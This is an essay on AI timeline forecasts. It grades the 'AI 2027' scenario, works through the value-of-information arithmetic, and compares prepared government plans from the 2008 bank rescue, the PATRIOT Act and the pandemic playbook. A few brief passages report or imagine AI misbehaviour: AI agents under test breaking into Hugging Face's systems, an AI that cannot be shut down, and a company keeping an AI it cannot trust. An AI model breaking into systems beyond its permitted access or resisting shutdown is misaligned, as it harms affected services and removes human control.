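Kokotajlo's date had moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Before that, both had moved earlier by much more, Lifland's by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025 and Kokotajlo's by about 40 years between 2018 and late 2020, though the team inferred his 2018 figure from a related forecast. A reader who saw only the January headlines would think both dates had been moving steadily later.

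The dates moved again in April 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, the team's timelines had shortened slightly further.

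One critic disapproved of the title "AI 2027" when the scenario appeared, because he thought the authors were sacrificing credibility in 2027 to get attention in 2025. Kokotajlo has since said that, of his three favourite titles, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better in hindsight. Another researcher thought the title hardly mattered. On this view, if AI is plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will care that the year was a little early, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

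### How much trust should a missed date cost?

In 2025 a LessWrong user proposed that people who worry about AI should relax if 2028 arrives and life still feels basically the same. The user feared that most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as either impossible or certain. If so, they will either forget *AI 2027* or use its failure to dismiss every other warning. Someone replied that their own median forecast was 2030 to 2032, so after a quiet 2027 they would still think there were only a few years left.

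The reply is right about the arithmetic. If someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2031, and it doesn't arrive by 2028, her chance for 2031 should fall to

(0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 44%.

That's hardly a reason to relax. But she should lower it further if she also expected dramatic changes before AGI and those haven't happened either.

A similar calculation shows how much credibility she should lose. Suppose an official trusts her and a sceptic equally, and the sceptic gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, the chance that she is the better guide drops from 50% to about 48%. If she had said 90%, it would drop to about 9%. The official should therefore lose much more trust in a confident forecaster than in a cautious one after a missed date, but can only do so by remembering the probability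 as well as the year.

Research on weather warnings suggests that false alarms can make later warnings less effective. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false, probably because residents had stopped taking shelter. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), participants decided whether to salt roads before a cold night. Those who saw probabilities trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a temperature, and they were less reluctant to act when the forecasts became less accurate. However, people get weather forecasts every day and can learn how often they fail, which they can't do with forecasts of AGI.

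It's hard to find a case where a missed AI forecast changed a decision about regulation. Opponents of regulation have dismissed warnings about AI before the predicted dates arrived. In August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, declared that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, since the leading models were bunched together rather than one pulling far ahead. *AI 2027* had come out only four months earlier, and its takeoff doesn't happen until 2027. Trump also rejected warnings about AI in September 2026, before the year in the title had begun. The "cry wolf" worry won't get a real test until 2028.

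### The case for saying it anyway

Forecasters who expect AGI soon can reply that anyone who believes this should say so loudly, so that people can respond with the right urgency and correct them in public if they're wrong. If short timelines turn out to be right, people who kept them private will have withheld a warning while there was still time to use it. Long timelines can also mislead people, and Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy's of doing so.

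The AI Futures Project has mostly done what this answer requires. It published its old medians alongside the new ones, added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword, and changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's assumptions. It plans to keep publishing regular updates, which so far have moved its forecasts in both directions.

Frequent revisions make forecasters more honest, but they also make planning harder. Wiblin (2026) describes how expected timelines shortened across the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then lengthened by even more later that year. A government that doubled its AI testing staff in the spring and cut them in the autumn would have done worse than one that ignored both changes.

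The argument for openness is weakest against the worry that a forecast will start a race. A forecaster who gets the date wrong can publish a correction, but she can't easily stop a rival who has already started building. She can at least write for readers who will accept her premise but reject her conclusion, by explaining alongside the date why winning the race wouldn't help if nobody can control the AI it produces, and by having someone who favours racing read the draft before publication.

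## Which details of a forecast can be predicted, and which matter to a decision?

The LessWrong commenter who wanted fewer forecasts complained that nobody can predict most of the details in them, and that many of the details wouldn't change what a powerful person ought to do. These are separate problems. Nobody can predict the week in which spies will try to steal a particular AI model, though the company's head of security would want to know. Almost anyone could have predicted in 2025 that chatbots would keep improving, but few officials would have acted differently after hearing it.

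### Why a long story is nearly always wrong somewhere

Imagine a scenario with ten details, each 80% likely and independent of the rest. The chance that all ten come true is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

An eleventh detail of the same kind lowers it to about 9%. Adding a detail can never make the whole story more likely.

People often find a forecast more likely when it includes more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that America and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that a break in relations would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, even though a break must be at least as likely as an invasion followed by a break. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it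 easier to imagine.

Scenario writers can fool themselves in the same way. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* warns that someone who has written out a future in great detail may overrate its chances. People judge an event more likely if they can easily picture it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. Tetlock's experts made a similar mistake about Quebec.

The 11% is too harsh on a well-made scenario, however, because its details usually depend on one another. Say there is a 70% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each detail is 95% likely, and a 30% chance that it's slow, in which case each is 45% likely. Each detail is still 80% likely overall, but the chance that all ten come true is now

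0.7 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.3 × 0.45¹⁰ ≈ 42%.

A scenario can also be useful when some of its details are wrong. Even if the ten details are independent, there's about a 68% chance that at least eight come true. The scenario's usefulness then depends on whether the reader relied on a detail that turned out wrong.

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast shows the difference between details that can be predicted and details that matter to a decision. Astral Codex Ten lists some of its mistakes. Kokotajlo expected America to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. A chip company that read the forecast in 2021 and began looking for customers outside China would have benefited from the warning, even though the date was wrong. A government that hired a large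 staff to fight AI propaganda would have wasted some of its money. The Diplomacy forecast probably made no difference to anyone outside AI research.

### What a forecast is worth to one decision

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect her choice to turn out if she learns something before making it. It depends on the decision as much as on the forecast.

Suppose a government can prepare for AGI for $10 billion. If AGI arrives by 2030 and the government hasn't prepared, the country loses $100 billion, and preparing would prevent the whole loss. If the probability of AGI by 2030 is p, staying unprepared costs $100p billion on average, so the government should prepare whenever p is above 10%.

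A minister who puts p at 30% should therefore prepare, because preparing costs 10 and not preparing has an expected cost of 30. Suppose a new forecast will either lower her estimate to 20% or raise it to 40%. She would prepare in both cases, so the forecast is worth nothing to this decision, however good it is. If she could know for certain whether AGI was coming by 2030, she would prepare only if it was. Her expected cost would fall from 10 to 0.3 × 10 = 3, so perfect knowledge is worth 7 to her, and no forecast can be worth more.

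The table shows how the answer depends on the decision and on how much the forecast could change the decision-maker's view. In the first three rows, the two results are equally likely.

| Cost of preparing ($ billion) | Her estimate moves from 30% to | Value of the forecast ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% or 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 5% or 55% | 2.5 |
| 25 | 20% or 40% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0% or 100% | 7 |

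In the second row, the probability falls to 5% half the time. When it does, she skips the cost of 10 and accepts an expected loss of 5, which saves her 5. In the third row, her threshold is 25% rather than 10%, so a forecast that was worthless in the first row could now change her decision.

The reader's starting point matters just as much. A sceptical minister who puts p at 5% would do nothing and expect to lose 5. If there is a one-in-five chance that a forecast would raise her estimate to 21%, and it would otherwise lower it to 1%, it's worth

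5 − (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.2.

So a forecast can be useless to people in AI safety, most of whom are far above any threshold like this, and still be valuable to an official just below it. But she has to read it, and if there's only a 5% chance that she does, its expected value falls from $2.2 billion to $110 million. That would still pay for many scenarios, though the sums here are invented and a real official's choices are rarely this large or this simple.

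Preparation rarely works completely. If it would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 20%, and the decision depends on whether p is 15% or 25%. Research on how well a safeguard works may then be more useful to the minister than research on when she'll need it.

### Is enough already known?

The head of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to indefinitely pause development of the most powerful AI models, argued in April 2025 that people in the field already know what they need to know. On this view, the danger had been too great and too close for at least two years, most updates to timelines make no difference to someone with a strong plan, and a plan that changes with every small revision is too fragile to be worth working on.

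The campaigner had also seen people make bad choices because of timelines. Some dropped projects that would do the most good around 2029, then spent months looking for something faster and ended up with something worse. They treated their median date as a deadline, as if work that produced results later would have no value.

Somebody replied that people do plan too much around a single year, but that better estimates would still be extremely useful. They argued that many of those who might take the most important actions, like the sceptical minister, don't yet believe that very powerful AI could arrive within the decade, and that evidence-based forecasts had already drawn some of them in, including people in governments. The campaigner preferred to reach such people by making the concern popular, arguing that forecasts frighten newcomers and invite quibbling about the numbers. Neither side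 offered evidence that its approach persuades more officials.

The campaigner is right that someone who already wants a pause learns little when the median forecast moves from 2030 to 2032. But the value of a pause still depends somewhat on dates. If politicians would tolerate a pause for only three years, one that began in 2027 would be over by 2030. It would help much more if the dangerous systems were due in 2028 than if they were due in 2036.

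### Which decisions turn on the date

In a 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that most people should have broad timelines, with probability spread over many years, rather than short or long ones. His median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years from then. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, had an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050.

Ord converted Kokotajlo's distribution into American presidential terms, which are easier to plan around. The distribution gave a 28% chance that AI as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

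Ord warned ministers against two mistakes. The first is choosing whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is waiting for the experts to agree. He doubts that they will until the change is almost here, when only crude responses will be left.

This uncertainty affects some choices less than people expect. Ord put only a one-in-five chance on transformative AI within five years, which is about how long a book needs to have much effect. Another book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, though he had once thought there was no time to write one. Whether to write a book depends much more on how good it will be than on whether the median forecast is 2034 or 2038.

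A decision turns on the date when the best choice for an early arrival is a bad one for a late arrival. Ord's example is export controls on AI chips. They slow China down at first, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it would have had 13 years to get good at it. Assume, purely for illustration, that the controls do 10 units of good if transformative AI arrives before January 2033 and 10 units of harm if it arrives later. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 63% chance of the earlier period, so the controls are worth

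0.63 × 10 − 0.37 × 10 = +2.6.

Ord's median is 2038, so he thinks the milestone has less than a 50% chance of arriving before 2033. On his forecast, the controls do more harm than good. The two men define the milestone slightly differently, but a forecast that moved an official from one view to the other should change her vote on the controls.

By contrast, protecting AI models from theft is worth doing on either view. An official setting a security budget could skip most of the argument about dates, and would learn more from a forecast of who might try to steal the models and how.

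Some readers of Ord's essay thought he gave the later dates too much weight. One argued that plans made for an early arrival of AI usually still help if it arrives late, while plans made for a late arrival are less useful if it arrives early. That's plausible for research on controlling AI, but export controls are an exception.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* promised that concrete predictions would let people check who was right. In early 2026, AI Futures Project checked its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculating a pace for each number the scenario gave for 2025. A pace of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The group concluded that reality was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

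That figure depends on the averaging method. The team first grouped its 15 numerical predictions into categories, which gave overall results between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have made the forecast look better, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the team thought equal counting would give that topic too much weight, because the team's main uncertainty is how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce.

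In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting about 21 months after its publication. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months become 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32, so the transition would start in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

| Detail | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
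|---|---|---|
| Best score in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

People can look at the same result and disagree about how bad the miss was. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench rose 13 percentage points from 72%, but by the team's count they rose only 2.5. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) describes a score of 82% in late September 2025 as remarkably close, three points short and a month late. It also gives Opus 4.1 a score of 80%, while the team gave it 74.5%. The scores probably differ because companies report a higher figure when they let a model use extra computing power.

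In August 2026, the estimate rose to between 70% and 90% of the story's pace. AI progress may have sped up, but the new calculation also left out some old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. The SWE-bench miss therefore no longer counted, and the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

The authors also judged that most of their descriptions of 2025 were on pace. This is weaker evidence, since they marked their own work and some of the wording was loose. They had written that companies would "frequently" update their models, and one reader gave this a B− or a B because it could mean every two months or every day. The authors admitted that other predictions were easy, such as that the leading company would have a written specification of how its AI should behave, which was already true when they published.

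For a decision-maker, the forecast's most important error is probably in how far the leading company is ahead of its rivals. A company with a six-month lead can spend three months on safety checks and stay in front, but a company with a one-month lead can do that only if its rivals agree to slow down too. An official who believed the story's figure might reasonably have left the problem to the leading company. Knowing the real lead would have given her a stronger reason to make rules that bind all the companies. The score on a coding test isn't as directly linked to anything she controls.

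Readers also pointed out that the leading company in the story uses its best models privately for a long time before releasing them, whereas by early 2026 the delay seemed to be about a month. One of the graders agreed. While the delay stays that short, a regulator can learn most of what she needs by testing products anyone can buy, but if it grows, she'll need access to the companies' internal models.

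### What other forecasters got right and wrong

*AI 2027*'s mistakes look fairly typical. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the team behind the scenario reported how well 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

Their median forecasts were very close to the results on two tests of AI's ability. They expected a score of 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. On a set of open-ended research tasks, where human experts score 1, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They did worse on cybersecurity, where they expected AI to solve 62% of a set of problems from professional contests and it solved 82%.

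They were much further off about what the rest of the world would do. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure in the survey may have caused part of this error, but a current one wouldn't have closed the gap. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

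Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted test results about as accurately as those who gave later dates. So a year of accurate forecasts about tests doesn't show whose date for AGI to believe.

### The attack on the timeline model

A forecast can also reach a reasonable answer by a bad route. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs under a pseudonym published a long critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. The model extrapolated AI's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, then all the doublings there could ever be take

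6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after five years, whether AI starts with tasks that take a second or tasks that take a week. Johnson's joke about a sloth with an abacus relies on this. The physicist argued that the forecasters had given too little reason to expect such a curve, and that a graph they had shared didn't match their own model.

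The authors admitted the error in the graph and some other mistakes, but said the criticisms didn't overturn their main conclusion that there was a serious possibility of an AI better than the best human programmers by 2027.

The faulty graph mattered when the forecasters graded their own predictions. On a measure of time horizons that requires AI to succeed 80% of the time, progress in 2025 ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast run of the model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph. Somebody who trusted the graph would have thought AI progress was a third slower than forecast when, according to the model, it was on schedule.

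The physicist's main objection has held up. By August 2026, the authors themselves had written that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and that disagreements about how sharply the trend bends could lead to vastly different dates. They now give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland noted that the original model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own estimate was 2030 because he suspected the model contained mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

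The critique would have mattered to the minister with a 10% threshold only if it had persuaded her that AGI by 2030 was less than 10% likely. But if she had been deciding on export controls, she would have had good reason to read all of it.

### The politics in the story

The scenario has been less accurate about politics than about technology. In an August 2026 update, its authors judged their section on early 2026, about AI automating coding, to be very accurate, but thought the section on the middle of the year was more of a miss. In that section, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. The authors said they weren't experts on China but would probably have heard if this had happened. Washington became alarmed about AI in the second half of 2026, about a year before a leaked memo causes an uproar in the story.

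The public's priorities have barely moved. *AI 2027* forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI in 2027 when the polling company Gallup asked them for the country's most important problem. Gallup's figures for autumn 2026 don't list AI separately, but 1% named the advancement of computers and technology. The 4% forecast could still come true in 2027, but its authors have already called their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest predictive error so far.

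They also wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, which seems fair. Somebody who fears losing her job to AI may tell Gallup that the biggest problem is unemployment rather than AI. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Gallup (2026) also found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. People are becoming more worried about AI, but hardly any think it matters more than prices or the government.

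Other forecasters expect a much bigger change. In August 2025, Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) estimated that 19.3% would give that answer in January 2028. By July 2026, the estimate had fallen to 11.7%, still almost three times the figure in *AI 2027*. Forecasters who think about AI every day may overestimate how much other people think about it.

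A senator has little reason to care whether 1% or 4% of people will vote based on AI, since both shares are small. The difference matters more to an advocacy group deciding whether to advertise to the public or meet with officials. If the share were heading for 20%, the group might do best to recruit voters and wait for politicians to follow. At 1%, it would be safer to start with the politicians.

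### What the writer finds out

The best argument for detail is that writing it out can expose flaws in a policy that sounds sensible in the abstract, even if none of the details come true. In October 2025, Kokotajlo's team proposed a test called "scenario scrutiny." Anyone who recommends an AI policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone is doing what serves their own interests.

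The team was drafting a scenario in which America and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. Each country would gain by continuing in secret while the other kept its promise, so neither could safely sign without a way to check. Much of the technology for checking didn't exist, so the team had to revise the scenario to include a crash programme to develop it. This also changed what they wanted governments to do now.

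Some invented dates show why it did. The pause is to begin in January 2029. If engineers need 30 months to build and test the equipment, and the two countries need another six to install it, work has to start by January 2026. If AGI comes five years later than the story assumes, the government will have spent some money sooner than it had to, and if AGI comes a year earlier, the programme is already late. Nobody can say which of these will happen, but in every case the countries need the equipment before they can trust the pause. The order of events is often easier to predict than the dates, and here an official needs only the order to decide what to fund first.

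An arms control negotiator could easily have told the team about the problem of verification, which has been central to nuclear treaties for decades. The team had thought about AI policy for years but hadn't given the problem enough weight until they had to address it in the story. People who include "a verifiable pause" in a list of recommendations may never consider who will verify it.

The team's other examples are less clear-cut. They argue that making AI companies legally liable for harm wouldn't help much at the crisis in *AI 2027*, when a company must either keep using an AI it can't trust or lose its lead to a Chinese rival. They accept that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a different story, in which liability works well. So whether a policy passes can depend on who picks the scenario, and whoever proposes the policy has a reason to pick one in which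 it works. AI Futures Project compares the test to asking a construction firm for blueprints. A firm that can't produce any shouldn't get the contract, but producing them isn't enough to win it.

The method is also harder to apply to leaders who don't follow their incentives. One reader thought it would fail for President Trump, whose tariffs and export policies the reader attributed to ego or whim. The team replied that a plan can assume a leader will behave irrationally, as long as its author states the assumption and argues for it. Stating the assumption lets readers examine it but doesn't make the leader's behavior easier to predict. The team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, depends on governments delaying superintelligence, and by the time Kokotajlo discussed it on a Lawfare podcast, he had changed his estimate of how likely they were to adopt the plan.

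The team sees other drawbacks too. It is hard to show in a story how sure the writers are of each part, because a sentence like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" is awkward. Readers may argue about details that don't matter, and writers may become attached to one future. The remedy is to test the policy in several futures. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by Britain's Government Office for Science for this purpose, describes five futures built from six major uncertainties. It leaves out anything the British government might do, so that officials can add their own policy and see what changes. The office expects the real future to mix elements of all five.

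Scenario scrutiny is a good reason to write scenarios, but they don't have to be long. The team says that more detail is better, but that even a single page is better than nothing. The writer also gets most of the benefit. An aide who would never read a 70-page forecast could spend an afternoon writing one page about her senator's bill, starting from the day it becomes law.

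## Are plans written in advance used when political will suddenly shifts?

The LessWrong commenter wanted people in AI safety to forecast less and prepare more for a sudden shift in political will, meaning the willingness of people in power to accept the downsides of acting on a problem. That advice only makes sense if governments use prepared plans in a crisis. Sometimes they do. American officials sketched a bank rescue five months before they needed one, and Congress put several old proposals into the USA PATRIOT Act within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. But in early 2020 the White House had a 69-page pandemic playbook and didn't use it.

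### Why the proposal has to come first

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of this in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three mostly separate "streams". In the first, officials notice problems. In the second, specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. The third is politics, including elections and the public mood. A policy window is a short period when the three come together, so that a problem has attention and decision-makers can adopt a proposal.

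Suppose a think tank drafts an incident-reporting law for AI companies in 2024 and nobody takes it up. A party that favours regulation then wins control of the relevant committee, and a few months later, in 2026, an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. The committee can now pass the draft. Writing a law from scratch might take six months, and by then its members could be dealing with another emergency, such as a hurricane.

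Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, quotes Kingdon's conclusion that once a window of opportunity opens "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Writing a proposal in advance isn't enough either, because specialists have to criticise it, change it and get used to it, which can take years or decades for a major reform. Kingdon described the people who do this work in Washington as waiting for a major opportunity.

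The economist Milton Friedman had made a similar point two years earlier, in a remark reprinted in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023). He said that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought his job was to keep alternative policies available until the politically impossible became inevitable. Friedman was describing his own side's strategy, so he had a motive to believe it worked.

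The main complaint about Kingdon's account is that it can explain almost any outcome after the fact. If a law failed, for example, a scholar can conclude that the streams must not have met. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's *Alive and Kicking at 40* cites reviews that found 645 scholarly articles applying the framework, and accepts that many earlier ones were isolated case studies. It answers that scholars now state testable hypotheses, such as that a subject is more likely to reach the agenda if a window opens, the streams are ready and somebody promotes the change. That's an improvement, but someone deciding whether to draft a law can't tell from this hypothesis how much the chances rise.

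Kingdon studied only how subjects get onto the agenda in the United States. Later researchers have adapted his account to other systems, and in autocracies they expect the leader's likely approval to matter most. A plan for an AI agreement with China would therefore have to suit the Chinese leadership as well as the American public. Kingdon also left it unclear who acts in each stream, a gap that Mukherjee and Howlett examine in *Who Is a Stream?* (2015). Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) warn that most windows of opportunity close before anyone can use them. Nobody seems to have counted how many prepared plans went unused, so famous cases can show how plans get used but not how often.

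### The Treasury's plan for the banks

By the spring of 2008, American banks held huge quantities of mortgage securities that few people wanted to buy, and the investment bank Bear Stearns had just failed. In April, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and two advisers, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, visited Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, the advisers had sketched a plan for what the government could do in a total financial meltdown, which they called "Break the Glass" after a fire alarm.

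The plan contained four options, and their fates differed a lot.

| Option in April 2008 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Buy up to $500 billion of mortgage securities from banks | The stated purpose of the October law, but the Treasury gave it up in November before buying any |
| Insure such securities against losses | Congress told the Treasury to offer this, and one bank, Citigroup, ended up using it |
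| Refinance homeowners' loans with a government guarantee | Congress passed a separate version in July 2008, which very few borrowers used |
| Buy shares in the banks | The Treasury committed $250 billion to this in October |

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Within a week, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy mortgage securities and similar assets. Its first draft of the bill was three pages long and barred courts from reviewing the Treasury secretary's decisions. The House voted down a longer version on 29 September. Congress passed the law on 3 October, after its leaders added tax breaks and more insurance for bank deposits.

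The law was broader than its stated purpose. Baily and Litan (2008) pointed out that the law also let the Treasury buy securities directly from banks that needed capital, and thought this might restore confidence more effectively than buying their bad assets. On 14 October the Treasury announced that it would buy securities from banks in this way, starting with the nine largest.

The April plan easily passes the hoop test from earlier, since the officials who asked for the money had written the plan five months before. Its effect is harder to judge, because economists were already discussing government purchases of mortgage assets and the Treasury would probably have thought of them in September anyway. The plan may have saved a few days of work when time was short. But having a favourite option ready may also have made officials slower to switch to buying shares, which Britain announced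 first. The most useful things were probably the plan's comparison of several options and a law loose enough to let the Treasury change its mind.

Few people outside the Treasury and the Federal Reserve knew about the plan. Secrecy was sensible, because news that the government was preparing for banks to fail could have started a panic. But because of it, members of Congress had no time to get used to the idea, and many heard from furious constituents before they heard a good explanation.

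*The Financial Crisis* (Swagel, 2009) gives a second example of a prepared plan. Swagel published it soon after leaving the Treasury, where he had been assistant secretary for economic policy. It focuses on the constraints that officials faced, and he called it "necessarily an incomplete history". In October 2007 the Treasury developed a proposal to prevent foreclosures, and Swagel writes that the Obama administration's programme of March 2009 was a refinement of it. If so, the idea lasted 17 months and survived a change of party. But Swagel was giving credit to his own department, and two teams of economists facing the same foreclosures could easily have come up with similar subsidies.

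### What was ready in September 2001

The Bush administration unveiled its anti-terrorism bill on 19 September 2001, eight days after the 9/11 attacks, and Congress passed the final version, the USA PATRIOT Act, about five weeks later (ACLU, *Wiretapping Provisions of Anti-Terrorism Legislation*, 2001). It changed surveillance, money laundering and immigration law. Officials could write such a broad law so quickly partly because many of its ideas predated the attacks.

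| Provision | Before September 2001 |
|---|---|
| "Roving" wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone, in intelligence cases | Police had used them against ordinary crime since 1986 |
| Nationwide orders to record whom a suspect contacts, including online | The Clinton administration and several senators proposed them in 2000 |
| Searches that the owner learns about only later | Senators put them in an anti-drug bill, and Congress took them out after criticism |
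| New powers against foreign banks suspected of money laundering | A House committee approved similar powers in 2000, and Senator Carl Levin introduced a bill in August 2001 |

The Department of Justice's *The USA PATRIOT Act* later claimed that Congress had made only "modest, incremental changes" by adapting existing legal principles to terrorism. The department wanted the law to sound mild. Its description fits roving wiretaps fairly well, but it fits the law as a whole less well. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act* says the law began as a Justice Department draft, to which Congress made substantial changes and additions. For example, the administration had wanted to detain some foreign suspects indefinitely, and Congress generally required it to charge them or start deporting them within seven days.

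Preparation probably mattered much more for some provisions than for others. A competent lawyer could have copied the rules on roving wiretaps from criminal law in an afternoon, so the attacks alone might have been enough to produce them. The rules on foreign banks were far more technical, and Levin's staff had already done the work for a bill that came out a month before the attacks. That bill seems to have been necessary, and so do the attacks, since similar proposals had failed the year before.

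### Two White House plans

In late 2021, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, the White House set up a small team from several departments to plan for an invasion. The team prepared responses to different kinds of attack, from a limited land grab to an assault on Kyiv, and tested them in tabletop exercises with senior officials. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and the United States and its allies announced large sanctions the same day.

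Those sanctions needed months of negotiation with European governments, so it would have been very hard to agree on them overnight. The planners also had advantages that people working on AI policy mostly lack. Intelligence agencies had told them roughly what was coming and when, and the president could impose sanctions under existing laws. But the forecast was wrong about what would happen next. Many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, and then had to supply Ukraine's army through years of conventional war.

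The pandemic playbook is the least encouraging case. Staff at the National Security Council wrote it in 2016, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and left it for the next administration. It listed questions for officials to ask at each stage of an outbreak, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment. When the press reported in March 2020 that the administration hadn't followed it, an official replied that the playbook was dated and newer policies had replaced it.

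That might be partly true, but most of the questions were still good. A more likely explanation is that the people who wrote the playbook had left, and most of their replacements had no particular reason to remember it. Using it also required someone who wanted to act, and in February 2020 President Trump was telling the public that the virus was under control.

In the other cases, people who knew the plan were still in a position to use it. Swagel and Kashkari were at the Treasury when Lehman failed, and Levin was still in the Senate. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a plan stays usable for about as long as its supporters are in office. A drafting group outside government could partly guard against their departure by giving its text to career officials and to staff in both parties.

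### Drafting a law for the next warning shot

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that makes the danger visible. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued after the November 2026 elections that people should write AI legislation now for the next warning shot. He thought Congress could already pass some popular measures. But President Trump opposed binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin doubted that a law strong enough to slow the AI race would get that many votes.

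He guessed that it would take another event at least as shocking as the one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The next event might be a similar break-in that interrupts services ordinary people use. The worst cases he imagined were an AI that nobody can fully shut down and a pandemic caused by AI. He argued that if willingness to act will predictably be 10 or 100 times greater after such an event, many people should prepare for that moment even while others work on today's bills. They would need to do their careful thinking beforehand and be ready to work 100-hour weeks.

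Wiblin expects politics to differ in three ways by then. Until now, people who write AI rules have tried to interfere with companies as little as possible, but an angry public might want interference for its own sake. Many more legislators would get involved, so the typical one would know much less about AI than those involved now. Politicians would also need a simple message to win public support for their measures, and he expects it to be "ban superintelligence".

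The first prediction is a good reason to prepare drafts of several strengths, because a bill written to pass in 2026 could look too weak the week after a disaster. The third is supported by what happened in 2008, when the Treasury had a technical plan but no simple explanation of why taxpayers should help banks, and its first bill failed. But a slogan also has to be turned into a legal definition. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the bill Sanders and Greg Casar announced in September would ban, among other systems, any that exceeds human cognitive ability. An inspector would struggle to decide whether a half-trained model will exceed human ability once training is finished.

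Wiblin's own ideas are partly an attempt to make the slogan workable. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) lists six, including government auditors inside companies and fast court review of political decisions by the regulator. He would also make companies use a minimum share of their computing power to serve customers. If a company has a million chips and the minimum is 50%, it can use up to 500,000 for research and training. Raising the minimum to 75% cuts that to 250,000. But a company that then doubles its supply of chips is back at 500,000, so the regulator would have to keep raising the minimum.

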